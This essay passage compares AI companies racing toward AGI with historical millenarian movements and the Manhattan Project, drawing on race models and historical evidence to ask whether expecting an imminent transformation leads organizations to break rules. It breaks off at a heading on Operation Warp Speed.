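A more recent paper, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), models why a company might race even if it expects AGI to do more harm than good. Firms in the model divide limited resources between speed and safety. As the number of firms grows, the industry devotes more of its resources to speed, and AGI, once built, becomes more likely to end in catastrophe. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative.

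Wioletta Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that firms continue to pursue AGI "because other firms are racing". A catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. As an invented example, suppose AGI is worth 100 to the winner, a catastrophe costs every firm 1,000, and the chance of catastrophe is 20%. Achieving AGI then has an expected value of −120. But if four other firms will build it anyway, a firm that stays out can expect −200, while one that joins with a one in five chance of winning can expect −184.

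Joining is the better choice if it raises the chance of catastrophe by less than about 1.6 percentage points. A firm near the front of the race might well exceed that, so the excuse is weaker for a leader than for a minor competitor. This is a problem for companies that say they must be at the frontier to have any influence.

With this model, the incentives view can also explain developers' public warnings about AI. A firm trapped in the race would like a rule that slowed all of its competitors too, so it can sincerely fear AGI and ask for regulation while spending billions to build it. In the model, a firm can also sometimes make the whole race safer by committing itself to caution, because rivals should then slow down as well. That works only if the rivals believe the commitment, which is difficult when a company can rewrite its own safety framework.

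In this model, giving every firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner. When there are few firms, it can also reduce the danger, because firms spend part of the extra resources on safety. So more computing power doesn't always mean more risk, even in a race.

### What the belief adds to a race

These findings do not depend on anyone expecting AGI within a few years. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the first AI will be extremely powerful, but their model does not specify when it will arrive. The teams would skimp on safety just as much if they expected to finish in 2060.

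Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, model two firms that must decide whether to release a possibly unsafe product now or test it first. Whoever releases first gains a larger share of the market, and a firm pays for only part of the harm it causes. These incentives can lead both to release too early, even when they would earn more in total if both waited. The economists say the same reasoning applies to driverless cars, so the problem isn't limited to firms building AGI. In their model, rivalry can also make firms release too late, if each waits for the other to release its product and reveal whether it is safe.

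Belief that transformative AI is imminent can make a race worse by making the prize seem closer. At a discount rate of 10%, a prize of $1 trillion is worth about $750 billion today if it is three years away, but only about $90 billion if it is 25 years away. A company that expects AGI in three years therefore has far more reason to spend heavily on speed than one that expects it in 25.

The belief may matter even more through its effect on enmity. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, enmity, e, measures how bad a rival's victory would be compared with a disaster. Losing a market harms a software company but doesn't kill its owners and staff, so e should be fairly low for an ordinary business that understands the danger. It approaches 1 for people who think the next few years will decide who rules the world and that their rival would rule it terribly. In the two-team example without information,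 increasing e from 0.5 to 1 raises the chance of disaster from zero to 50%. International rivals may behave similarly. According to Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed*, when rivals are only moderately hostile, a country that is behind uses a risky technology only if it catches up.

The model also supports the restraint view. In the two-team example, a team that saw no danger in its own AI would choose s = 0, so only belief in that danger keeps safety as high as 0.5. A developer in this model is safest when it fears its own AI a great deal and its rivals very little.

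### Undergraduates, seminarians and AI companies

The students in Dal Bó's experiment could gain 17.5 cents by cheating a cooperative partner whom they would never meet. Unlike those students, an AI company has lawyers, a reputation at stake and people to answer to. Breaking a contract also usually takes the consent of several people, including some whose job includes raising objections. That might make the company more careful than a student, but it might also spread responsibility so widely that no one person feels it. The experiments are evidence that short horizons and haste push people in a certain direction, but they don't show how far those pressures would push an organization.

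The percentages from the race models are even less useful as forecasts. They depend on choices such as how the modelers spread capability among the teams, and on the assumption that safety always slows a team down. That assumption often fails in practice. For example, a company that can monitor its AI agents reliably may be able to let them work unsupervised for longer, which makes them worth more to customers.

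The models are most useful as a warning against inferring motives from conduct. A developer that is terrified of AI and one that cares only about market share can both cut back on safety when rivals do. If a company raced, or asked for regulation while racing, we can therefore infer little from that about what its leaders expect.

A more direct experiment would randomly assign employees of technology companies to read a well-argued forecast of AGI in either three years or thirty. They would then decide whether to skip a security review, honor an inconvenient contract or use a dataset of doubtful legality, with the same amount of money at stake in both groups. This would vary the belief without varying the rivalry. However, an afternoon's reading might have little effect on people who have spent years among colleagues who expect AGI soon, and their answers would have no real consequences for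 them.

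## Religious and revolutionary groups that expected the world to change soon

Religious sects and revolutionary parties have often spent years expecting a new world. Some gave up rules that nearly everyone around them kept, while others obeyed the rules more carefully as the expected day came closer.

Millenarianism is the belief that a total transformation of society is coming, often after a catastrophe. *The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) notes that some scholars use the word only for the catastrophic version and call a more peaceful arrival "millennialism", but many writers use the two terms interchangeably. Antinomianism is the belief that moral or religious law no longer binds people who live in a new age or are about to enter one. A millenarian need not be an antinomian, since expecting Judgment Day soon can be a strong reason to keep the commandments.

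### The followers of Sabbatai Zevi

In 1665 and 1666, Jews in many countries came to believe that Sabbatai Zevi, a mystic from Smyrna in the Ottoman Empire, was the Messiah. His followers expected Zevi to go to the sultan and depose him by a miracle, and many felt they were already living in a redeemed world. Instead, Zevi converted to Islam. Scholem's essay *The Holiness of Sin*, better known as "Redemption Through Sin", is the standard account of what Zevi's followers later did to Jewish law.

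Many followers gave up on him. Those who stayed reasoned that God would not deceive a whole people, so the conversion had to be part of the plan. They decided the Messiah had gone down into the realm of evil to rescue sparks of holiness trapped there, but they disagreed about what this meant for everyone else.

The moderates thought that only the Messiah had to do such a thing. In their view, redemption had begun, but Jews were still in exile and the outside world looked the same, so ordinary believers should keep following the law. They did allow themselves a few changes. Nathan of Gaza, the movement's prophet, told them to stop using an older set of mystical meditations, because these belonged to an ordinary weekday and it was now "the eve of the Sabbath".

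The radicals thought it was wrong to leave the Messiah to fight evil alone. Some argued that sin was impossible in a redeemed world, others that believers had to break the old law before they could be free. Both concluded that believers should now fulfill the Torah by violating it in secret. They broke biblical prohibitions, including sexual ones, and their leaders commonly repeated a blessing that praised God for permitting the forbidden.

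The radicals in Zevi's movement broke the law because they thought the new age had already started and brought different rules with it. Expecting the world to end before they were punished can't explain decades of lawbreaking. The radical wing grew after Zevi's conversion, and the movement lasted about 150 years.

Older ideas also supported the belief. Zevi had studied mystical books with antinomian leanings in his youth, according to *Tracing The Antinomian Trajectory Within Sabbatean Messianism*. Scholem puts more weight on the Marranos, Iberian Jews who had outwardly become Christians while practicing Judaism in secret. Many of Zevi's followers were Marranos or their descendants, and a Messiah who outwardly adopted another religion made sense to them.

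### Münster and Aum Shinrikyo

In February 1534 Anabaptists, Protestants who baptized adults, won control of the city council in Münster, Germany. Their prophet Jan Matthys taught that Christ would return at Easter and that only Münster would be spared. The new rulers expelled people who refused adult baptism, took their property and abolished private ownership of money. On Easter Sunday Matthys rode out with a few men against the army besieging the city, and the besiegers killed him.

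His successor, Jan of Leiden, introduced polygamy that summer and had himself proclaimed king. He justified polygamy by citing the Old Testament patriarchs and God's command to multiply. Opponents inside the city rebelled, and he executed dozens of them. Münster's rulers replaced the old rules with new ones that were often harsher, making adultery and blasphemy capital crimes. The besiegers retook the city in June 1535.

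A siege can explain some of this without prophecy, since surrounded cities often seize food and money and punish dissent, but it doesn't explain polygamy so easily. The preacher Melchior Hoffman, who had inspired many of these Anabaptists, also expected the end within a year or so, but he did not want believers to take up arms. He went willingly to prison in Strasbourg to wait for the end, and died there about ten years later.

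Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group led by Shoko Asahara, released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands. Asahara had predicted that a catastrophic war would come around the end of the century, and he later brought the date forward. He taught that his followers had to survive the war and build a new society. He justified murder as *poa*, a Buddhist term for guiding someone's consciousness at death. Aum claimed that killing people in this way could save them from bad karma and send them to a better rebirth.

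Aum first killed on purpose in 1989, when the predicted war was still about ten years away. The victim was a member who wanted to leave and knew that the leaders had concealed another member's accidental death. Aum was about to apply for legal recognition as a religion, and a scandal could have ruined its chances. Any organization might have wanted to hide the accidental death, but Aum's doctrine let the killers think of murder as a kindness. By the time of the subway attack, the police were preparing to raid the group, and Asahara hoped to disrupt them.

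### The Bolsheviks

The historian Yuri Slezkine argued in *The House of Government* (2017) that the Bolsheviks were also a millenarian sect, although they hated religion. After they seized power in Russia in 1917, many expected revolution to spread across Europe within months. By October 1920 Lenin was more patient, and told the Young Communist League that people then aged fifteen would be living in a communist society in ten or twenty years. In the same speech, excerpted in *Lenin on the Komsomol*, he said that "our morality is entirely subordinated" to the interests of the workers' class struggle.

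Lenin defined the dictatorship of the proletariat in 1918 as rule "unrestricted by any laws". Samuel Farber, a socialist critic of the Bolsheviks, writes in New Politics that this allowed the government to punish people for belonging to the bourgeoisie during the Red Terror of 1918, including some who worked for the government. It also allowed the secret police to act openly outside the law. Leon Trotsky, who had organized the Red Army, defended revolutionary methods in *Their Morals and Ours* (1938), writing that a means is permissible if it "really" leads to the liberation of mankind. Farber finds it striking that Trotsky could not name even one or two acts, such as torture or rape by soldiers, that would always be forbidden.

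The philosopher John Dewey agreed with Trotsky that only consequences can justify an act. But Dewey (1938), in *On Their Morals and Ours*, objected that Trotsky had not looked at the consequences and had instead deduced what revolutionaries had to do from a supposed law of history, the class struggle. In Dewey's view, this left the class struggle "automatically absolved from all need for critical examination", however badly it turned out.

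It is much less clear how much the expectation of a new world caused the terror. The Red Terror followed attacks on Bolshevik leaders, and the government was fighting a civil war. But Farber gives evidence that makes the emergency a weaker excuse. He cites the revolutionary Victor Serge, who said there was perfect order behind the front and that ordinary courts could have worked there. He also reports that many local Bolshevik leaders in Petrograd opposed the indiscriminate arrests and killings, although they presumably wanted the same future as Lenin.

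Historians disagree about Slezkine's thesis that the Bolsheviks were a religious sect. Jacobin's *The Making of the Soviet Ruling Class* (2020) admires Slezkine's book but calls this portrait "a travesty of history". Sheila Fitzpatrick, reviewing the book in the London Review of Books, accepts that Lenin was a millenarian until the revolution, "after which responsibility sobered him up", but thinks other Bolsheviks were practical people who never expected paradise. If she is right, Lenin's government acted most lawlessly after his millenarian hopes had faded.

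David-Fox (2018), in *Bolshevik Millenarianism as Academic Blockbuster*, points out that revolutions without millenarian hopes have followed a similar course, which Slezkine does not explain. According to The New York Review of Books, Slezkine also places the Bolsheviks among many other millenarian sects, including the Mormons and Jehovah's Witnesses. Since Jehovah's Witnesses have not carried out a terror, millenarianism alone can't explain why the Bolsheviks did.

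### Groups that waited

William Miller, a farmer and Baptist preacher in New York State, calculated from the Bible that Christ would return by the spring of 1844. When the spring passed, another preacher in the movement set the date at October 22, and Miller eventually accepted it. Tens of thousands of Americans believed them. As the day approached, some left their crops in the fields or closed their shops. Many also paid their debts and confessed old wrongs, because they wanted to meet Christ with a clear conscience.

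Most Millerites went on obeying ordinary moral rules when Christ didn't come. But a few small groups decided the new age had begun invisibly. Some of their members refused to work because they believed the world had entered a thousand-year Sabbath, and neighbors accused some of sexual misconduct. As with Zevi's followers, the people who stopped following the rules thought the event had already happened.

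In a 1966 book, Jehovah's Witnesses calculated that 6,000 years of human history would end in the autumn of 1975 and suggested that Christ's thousand-year reign might begin then. Leaders did not promise this, but many members expected it. Some put off education or sold their homes to spend the remaining time preaching, and in 1974 an official newsletter praised those who had sold. The Witnesses refused military service and blood transfusions, sometimes in defiance of the law, but these rules were older than the prediction. The approach of 1975 did not lead them to permit theft, fraud or violence.

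Both groups stopped being prudent but still respected what they owed to other people. Like Harold Camping's followers, they expected God to judge them soon, which gave them a reason to settle their debts. An AI developer who expects a transformation has no equivalent reason to settle debts before it arrives.

### What separates the two sets

In *How the Millennium Comes Violently* (2000), Catherine Wessinger tries to explain why only some millenarian groups become violent. She uses the term "ultimate concern" for the goal that matters most to a believer. She thinks groups are most dangerous when they will kill or die for that goal and feel it is about to fail, either because outsiders are attacking them or because of their own weaknesses. In her account, Aum was a fragile group whose leader had made promises he couldn't keep, and outside critics made this worse.

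Richard Landes, in *Heaven on Earth* (2011), distinguishes active believers, who think they must help bring the new age about, from passive ones, who think God or some other force will do it. He also asks whether they expect the change to come through destruction or peaceful transformation. Groups that believe they must destroy the old world are the most dangerous. The table applies these distinctions, along with the question of who had the power to change the rules.

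| Group | Who had to bring the new age about | Pressure from outside | Who could change the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radical followers of Zevi | The Messiah, with believers' help | Bans and persecution by rabbis | Leaders with secret teachings |
| Moderate followers of Zevi | The Messiah | Bans and persecution by rabbis | Mostly nobody, since the old law still applied |
| Anabaptists in Münster | God, with armed believers | A siege | A prophet, later a king |
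| Aum Shinrikyo | Asahara and his followers | Lawyers, journalists and police | Asahara |
| Bolsheviks | The party and the working class | Civil war and assassinations | Party leaders |
| Millerites | God | Ridicule and expulsion from churches | Nobody, since members could read the Bible themselves |
| Jehovah's Witnesses | God | Bans in some countries, with severe violence in Malawi | A small central leadership |

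The groups differed most clearly in whether believers thought they had to act. Persecution doesn't distinguish them well. In Malawi, mobs beat Jehovah's Witnesses and drove thousands of them out of the country in the years before 1975, but the Witnesses did not fight back. Their leaders had also reinterpreted doctrine several times. Zevi's moderate and radical followers faced the same hostile rabbis.

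But this evidence comes from a handful of cases, and the causation could run the other way. People who already want to break rules may be attracted to a doctrine that tells them to act. Believers can also act peacefully. Many nineteenth-century American Protestants hoped to prepare the world for God's kingdom by campaigning against slavery and alcohol. What believers think they must do seems to matter at least as much as whether they think they must act.

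How soon a group expected the world to change explains little about how far it broke its usual rules. The Millerites expected the change on an exact day, and most of them kept the rules. Zevi's radical followers, who had no date, and the Bolsheviks, who expected it within a decade or two, broke more of them. If belief in an imminent transformation loosened limits mainly by making later penalties seem unimportant, the groups with the shortest deadlines should have behaved worst, but the Millerites did not.

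### When the day passes

The best-known study of a failed prophecy is *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, had announced that a flood would devastate North America on December 21, 1954, and that flying saucers would rescue her followers first. The psychologists and their paid observers secretly joined the group. They reported that the believers made little effort to recruit before the date but began seeking publicity after it passed. This became a famous example of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict with each other or with the facts. The psychologists argued that the believers eased this discomfort by trying to convert others.

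In *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, Kelly (2025) compared the book with Festinger's newly opened papers and with UFO magazines of the time. The group had been recruiting for months before December, through letters, articles and talks with local teenagers. Martin said in 1955 that she hadn't really expected a saucer to pick her up physically. The group broke up. Kelly concludes that the book's central claims are false and that its writers knew they were false.

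The researchers also interfered with what they were studying. Martin regarded Riecken as a spiritual authority and called him Brother Henry. After the saucers failed to arrive, he mocked her first explanation and walked out, then came back and announced that his doubts were gone. She brightened and began writing a message saying that the group's goodness had persuaded God to call off the flood. That message became the book's main evidence of renewed faith.

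Kelly's evidence against the claim about recruiting is strong. His case that everyone lost their faith is somewhat weaker, because it rests partly on later writings that don't mention the flood. Martin and her two closest followers, Charles and Lillian Laughead, also went on believing in messages from aliens. They dropped a specific forecast but kept the worldview behind it. AI developers might do the same if 2029 passes without a transformation, but one tiny group is poor evidence that they would.

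Other researchers who followed groups through a failed prophecy mostly found that the failure hurt the groups. Kelly cites two studies of Jehovah's Witnesses in which members became less successful at winning converts, or tried less hard to win them, after predicted dates failed. He argues that scholars have overestimated how often such movements survive, because groups that last are easier to find and study than groups that have dissolved.

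Violence creates a similar bias. Historians have written many books about Münster and Aum, but a congregation that expected the world to end and then returned to ordinary life leaves little to write about. Thelot mentions a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predicted dates for the apocalypse, and that list must omit many obscure groups. If ten of 200 predictions had led to violence, the rate would be 5%, but we would still need the rate among similar groups that set no date to learn whether the prediction mattered. Anyone who starts with Münster, Aum and the Bolsheviks will find that every group expecting a new world broke rules, because those groups were chosen for their rule-breaking.

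### The comparison with AI developers

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, compared predictions about AI to religious prophecy in a 2008 article, "Apocalyptic AI". His subjects were the futurists Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, who expected machines to bring about a kind of paradise and free people from their bodies. Thelot extends the comparison to today's warnings about superintelligence, arguing that they follow the same steps as older prophecies: a flawed world, a time of trials, a threat to everyone's survival, a rescue and then a utopia. Thelot concludes that the warnings should matter less to policymakers and are more interesting as an expression of ancient fears.

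That conclusion doesn't follow, because Thelot also uses an approaching asteroid as an example of the same pattern, and astronomers could be right about an asteroid. Moynihan, in *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates*, accepts that Christian ideas have shaped how people imagine superintelligence, but says the risks are very real. He also distinguishes apocalypse, which completes the moral order of the universe, from extinction, which ends morality and leaves an indifferent universe. People who fear extinction have no promised kingdom to justify their actions, though they may use the size of the loss as a justification instead.

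Moynihan compares people who want to speed up AI with the Brethren of the Free Spirit, medieval mystics who supposedly thought that union with God put them above morality. But much of what we know about the Brethren comes from their persecutors. The historian Robert Lerner has argued that they were never an organized sect and that the stories of their immorality were greatly exaggerated. They are therefore a weak precedent for people acting immorally because they believe moral rules don't apply to them.

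The philosopher Émile Torres makes the broadest version of the comparison. With the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, Torres coined the term TESCREAL for a bundle of movements that includes transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. In Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?*, Torres calls the bundle a secular religion that has shaped all the major AI companies. Sam Altman, for example, has said that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a leading rationalist, played an important part in the decision to start OpenAI. The philosopher Seth Lazar replies that the idea is "highly polemical" and leaves out much of AI's history. Even if Torres is right about where the companies' ideas came from, that doesn't show the ideas led anyone to break a rule.

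Ozy Brennan, a rationalist writer, raises a more useful objection. Torres groups the investor Marc Andreessen with people who fear AI, but Brennan says Andreessen expects AI to be about as transformative as the internet, while many safety advocates think it could kill everyone or make people immortal. Andreessen is a prominent opponent of regulation, and Yudkowsky wants governments to shut development down. If Brennan has described their views correctly, Andreessen expects less change from AI than Yudkowsky does and wants fewer limits on it. That fits the restraint view, but it also fits the incentives view, because Andreessen invests in technology companies.

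Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard, told Religion News Service that each side is so confident that "their view of AI justifies almost anything". But when a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Altman's home in 2026, safety advocates overwhelmingly condemned the attack, and Yudkowsky insisted that "only law can prevent extinction". Police arrested a 20-year-old who had written about his fear of human extinction and whose family said he had a history of mental illness.

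The historical groups differ most clearly in whether they waited for the change or tried to bring it about, and AI developers belong with those that tried. The Millerites could only wait for Christ, whereas developers are building the technology they predict. Developers don't face persecution, but Wessinger's account suggests that a rival's progress might have a similar effect if staff think it could ruin everything they are working for. Company leaders can also rewrite their own safety frameworks, but they have much less power over their staff than Asahara had over his followers. Someone who left an Aum commune could lose home, friends and hope of salvation at once. An AI researcher who objects can usually find another well-paid job, and courts, investors and reporters are watching the company.

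The other big difference is that AI forecasters can compare their predictions with what models do each month, and some have moved their dates later as well as earlier. Miller's followers had no way to measure whether Christ's return was getting closer. But movements with testable evidence can still fall into this kind of thinking. David-Fox borrows the historian Erik van Ree's term for the Soviet order, "faith-evidence hybrid." The Bolsheviks had to rely on real engineering and economics to build anything, but they took their final goal on faith.

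AI companies may also be a hybrid, with far better evidence. Benchmarks can show that a model writes software or proves theorems, but not that a particular company is the safest one to build AGI or that the world would be worse off if it stopped. Those last two beliefs would do the most to excuse breaking a rule. Dewey's objection to Trotsky applies to a developer who deduces from the inevitability of AGI that their company must build it first, without examining the consequences of the company's work.

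## Urgent state projects: the atomic bomb and the Covid-19 vaccines

Governments have also hurried to build something new because they thought the alternative was catastrophe. In 1942 the United States began the Manhattan Project, a secret effort to build an atomic bomb, largely out of fear that Nazi Germany would build one first. In May 2020, when Covid-19 was killing more than a thousand Americans a day, the US government began Operation Warp Speed, which aimed to have 300 million doses of vaccine ready by January. The leaders of both projects had good reason to hurry, but they differed greatly in how they treated the people they put at risk.

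### Eighteen patients

The Manhattan Project needed thousands of people to work with plutonium, and nobody knew how much of it a body could safely hold. Its doctors wanted to estimate the amount inside a worker by measuring the plutonium in urine and feces, so they could take the worker off the job in time. Moss and Eckhardt, in *The Human Plutonium Injection Experiments*, call this test essential for protecting the workers. To calibrate it, the doctors injected hospital patients with known amounts of plutonium.

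The Manhattan Project's plutonium injections began on April 10, 1945, with Ebb Cade, a 53-year-old construction worker hospitalized in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, after a car accident. Apart from his injuries, he was apparently healthy. A doctor who said he had given the injection later reported that nobody had obtained Cade's consent. Doctors went on to inject seventeen more patients in Rochester, Chicago and California.

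ACHRE, the advisory committee that President Bill Clinton set up in 1994 to investigate human radiation experiments, concluded that the patients injected with plutonium probably hadn't consented. A Chicago researcher recalled telling patients that the injection was "not necessarily" for their benefit, which was misleading, because no doctor expected it to benefit them. The committee accepted that the researchers cared about national security and worker safety, and that their results still protect people who work with plutonium. It nevertheless called the experiments unethical. The project could have kept the name of the metal secret and still asked patients whether they wanted to take part.

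The doctors tried to limit the harm by choosing people who weren't expected to live long, but their predictions were often wrong. *Survival, Causes of Death, and Estimated Tissue Doses* (Rowland and Durbin, 1975) found that eight of the 18 patients had lived at least eight years and four were still alive. Plutonium did not appear to have caused any of the deaths that could be traced, although six patients had received doses to the bone high enough to risk cancer.

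Only three of the 18 plutonium injections took place before Japan surrendered, and the last was on July 18, 1947. The race for the bomb may explain why the experiment began, but it can't explain why doctors injected 15 more people in peacetime without properly asking them for consent. The doctors still had a reason to want the data, since the government was still making plutonium, but any factory doctor might have the same kind of reason.

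The doctors may not have needed an emergency to justify this to themselves. In the 1940s many researchers experimented on patients without telling them, and a 1946 letter about the California injections described this as normal practice in the hospital.

A second experiment in the same project suggests that secrecy mattered more than haste. In November 1944, doctors in Rochester began giving patients polonium, another radioactive element that the bomb required. According to Moss and Eckhardt, they outlined the problem to patients and asked for volunteers, and five people took part. The doctors evidently had time to ask, even though the war was still on. Polonium was not yet classified, so they may have named it, but the evidence of what they told the volunteers is thin.

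The Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency, took over from the Manhattan Project in January 1947 and soon had to decide whether to publish a report on two of the Chicago patients. ACHRE found that an official who reviewed it for release warned of a "devastating lawsuit" and bad publicity. Scientific directors at one of the commission's laboratories said that publication wouldn't harm the national interest, but the commission kept the report secret.

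That April the commission's general manager, Carroll Wilson, set rules for future experiments. Researchers had to expect that the treatment might help the patient, and two doctors had to certify that the patient understood and agreed. The 17 injections given by then had met neither requirement, which became a reason to keep the injections secret. When the last patient, Elmer Allen, received his injection in July, two doctors certified that he had agreed to an experiment. ACHRE doubts that he knew the injection couldn't help him. In the 1970s officials misled his doctor about why they wanted to examine him again.

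In a review by Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, *Introduction to the Human Studies Project* (Inkret, Taschner and colleagues, 1995) says that doctors, scientists and politicians forgot the patients "somewhere in the feverish pace". That may be true of 1945, but officials who were worried about a lawsuit in 1947 had not forgotten the patients.

### Could the bomb ignite the air?

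The physicists took much more care over a danger that would have killed everyone. An atomic bomb splits heavy atoms, but its heat might also make light atoms fuse and release more energy. In 1942 some physicists worried that a bomb could start a runaway reaction in the nitrogen of the atmosphere or the hydrogen of the oceans. According to Nautilus, J. Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed Los Alamos, took the problem to Arthur Compton, who led the plutonium work in Chicago.

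Compton told the writer Pearl Buck in 1959 that it would have been "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. If he remembered correctly, he had set a limit on the risk that he would not have exceeded even to prevent a German victory. Published accounts disagree about what the limit was. The physicist Adrian Kent, in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, gives it as three in a million and says the calculated risk was slightly lower. Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, gives it as one in three million. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a risk of three in a million meant an expected loss of about 6,900 lives, and one in three million meant about 770.

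Neither number deserves much trust. Kent finds it hard to see how any meaningful calculation could have produced either. The physicists were asking whether the reaction would lose energy faster than it produced it, and they concluded that it would. Any remaining risk came from the chance that their reasoning was wrong, which they couldn't calculate from that same reasoning. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, told Horgan that the idea of setting the atmosphere on fire never worried him.

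Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, is more critical. He quotes the physicists' report on the problem, in which they end by calling further work "highly desirable", and objects that the test went ahead anyway. However, the report dates from 1946, a year after the test. Its calculations were older, but the project's leaders can't have read that sentence before the test.

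His complaint about who decided is stronger. The physicists who checked the risk also wanted to know whether their bomb worked, and no outsider reviewed their answer. Even presidential approval was little more than a formality. Anders (1988), in *The President and the Atomic Bomb*, traces it to a meeting of just over half an hour on December 30, 1944, when Franklin Roosevelt approved a progress report which said that a test would probably be desirable. Anders thinks those present probably did not discuss the test. Harry Truman became president the following April, and General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, later described Truman's role as "one of noninterference".

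### The people downwind

The test, code-named Trinity, took place in the New Mexico desert on July 16, 1945. A month earlier James Nolan, a Los Alamos doctor, had brought Groves a plan to protect people from fallout, the radioactive dust that a bomb throws into the air. Groves feared that precautions would attract attention, and he asked whether Nolan was some kind of propagandist for the Hearst newspapers. He eventually agreed to have radiation monitors and about 160 soldiers ready to evacuate people, but nobody warned nearby ranchers and towns.

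Groves rushed the Trinity test because he wanted a result in time for Truman's meeting with Stalin at Potsdam. Germany had surrendered ten weeks earlier and was not a reason to hurry. The team fired the bomb after a night of thunderstorms, although rain could have washed radioactive dust down onto people. The Army then told newspapers that an ammunition store had exploded. Monitors found a family living close to one of the most contaminated places, and the Army left the family there.

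Five days after the Trinity test, Stafford Warren, the Manhattan Project's medical director, told Groves that the radioactive dust had been a potentially very serious hazard. He advised holding any similar test where nobody lived within 150 miles. Researchers at the National Cancer Institute estimated in 2020 that the fallout had probably caused several hundred cancers. Congress did not extend compensation to people downwind in New Mexico until 2025.

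So the same project was careful about a tiny risk of killing everyone but fairly careless about a much larger risk of harming a few thousand strangers. This fits the restraint view, which predicts care about catastrophe but no special care about ordinary rules. But a general who cared only about secrecy might have done the same, since checking the physics in private revealed nothing, while warning the ranchers would have exposed the project.

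### After Germany dropped out

Robert Furman, who ran Groves's foreign intelligence, said the whole project was "built on fear" that the enemy had the bomb or would get it first, according to the Nuclear Museum. If that fear drove the work, the work should have slowed when the fear went away.

The fear of a German atomic bomb lost its basis in November 1944, when the Alsos Mission, a team that followed the Allied armies to investigate German science, captured papers in Strasbourg. They showed that Germany had no atomic weapons and was far behind on reactors. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific leader, called the evidence "irrefutable" in a passage included in the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*. Work on the American bomb then sped up, and Trinity, the first atomic test, took place eight months after the discovery.

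Groves recorded his reasons at the time. *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb* (Byers, 2002) quotes his note of a March 27, 1945 conversation with the under secretary of war. The two men agreed that Germany's defeat "would remove the race element from the picture" but not the need to go ahead. Groves also said that anyone who flinched from using the bomb would make a mess of everything, including "the reputations of everyone who had authorized" the work. In *Atomic Fission Bombs*, an April 1945 memorandum for the secretary of war, he wrote that the bomb should help win the war quickly and save American lives, and that the country would be safer if it kept its lead in atomic weapons.

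The project's military committee had discussed dropping the first bomb on a Japanese fleet as early as May 1943. The war with Japan was also a serious reason to continue, because an invasion planned for November 1945 would have killed a great many people. A project can lose its original purpose and find another that is just as good, but this new purpose received troublingly little scrutiny from outside the project. The committee that recommended using the bomb on Japan included two of the project's senior administrators, and its panel of scientific advisers consisted of Oppenheimer, Compton and two other leading physicists from the project.

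Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, had joined to deter Hitler from using a bomb. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his 1985 essay, he describes a dinner in March 1944 at which Groves said that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviet Union. Rotblat was shocked, since Russians were dying by the thousand to hold off the German army, but he stayed for another eight months. He told the National Security Archive that he couldn't rule out the Germans finding a shortcut. When he heard late in 1944 that they had given up their bomb project, he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

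Rotblat's departure may have been less simple than he made it sound. Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, reports that Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, argues the British partly pushed him out. Groves was in a dispute with the British over French scientists, and it suited the head of the British team to remove anyone who wasn't British. Rotblat's wife was also trapped in Poland. But he had a reason to leave that didn't depend on any of this, and his account of his beliefs fits the dates.

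Rotblat gives several reasons why others stayed. Most often, they said they wanted to find out whether the theory was right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan. Others agreed that the work should have stopped but feared for their careers. Most, he thought, had no moral scruples about it and were happy to let someone else decide. The physicist Richard Feynman said much later that in the rush of the work he had forgotten to think about why he joined. This is close to what Darley and Batson found when they hurried their seminarians.

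Secrecy also kept scientists from influencing one another. Before Rotblat left Los Alamos, the head of security made him promise not to tell colleagues why, and they agreed he would say he was worried about his wife. In Chicago, where the work was less frantic, young scientists held seminars on the bomb's future even though the Army had ordered them to meet only in twos and threes.

Those discussions led to two protests. In June 1945 a committee chaired by the physicist James Franck advised showing the bomb to the world in an uninhabited place before using it on a city, and warned that a surprise attack would start an arms race. Four days after Compton forwarded this report, the project's scientific panel replied that it saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". On July 17 the physicist Leo Szilard and 69 colleagues signed a petition asking Truman not to use the bomb unless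 Japan had seen detailed surrender terms and refused them. Truman never saw the petition, and according to Saunders in *Principles for the AGI Race*, Groves responded to it by looking for evidence that Szilard had broken the law.

The petitioners were unusual among their colleagues, most of whom accepted some military use of the bomb. In a poll of 150 scientists in Chicago that month, 46% wanted a military demonstration in Japan followed by another chance to surrender, and 15% wanted to use the bomb in whatever way would be most effective. Only 2% wanted to keep it out of the war.

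Groves later revisited one exception he had made under pressure. In a November 1946 letter, which Wellerstein reproduces, he told the incoming head of the Atomic Energy Commission that he had employed some people despite doubting their loyalty, because the project needed their knowledge. With the emergency over, he recommended removing them. The new head replied that Groves had kept them for more than a year after Hiroshima, so he couldn't have thought them very dangerous.

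The United States later raced against a rival that was far behind. In the late 1950s politicians and Air Force officers warned of a "missile gap", meaning that the Soviet Union would soon have many more long-range nuclear missiles than the United States. John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960. By September 1961 American intelligence, using satellite photographs, estimated that the Soviet Union had between 10 and 25 launchers, and even that was too high. The United States still went on to deploy 1,000 of its new Minuteman missiles.

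### Operation Warp Speed

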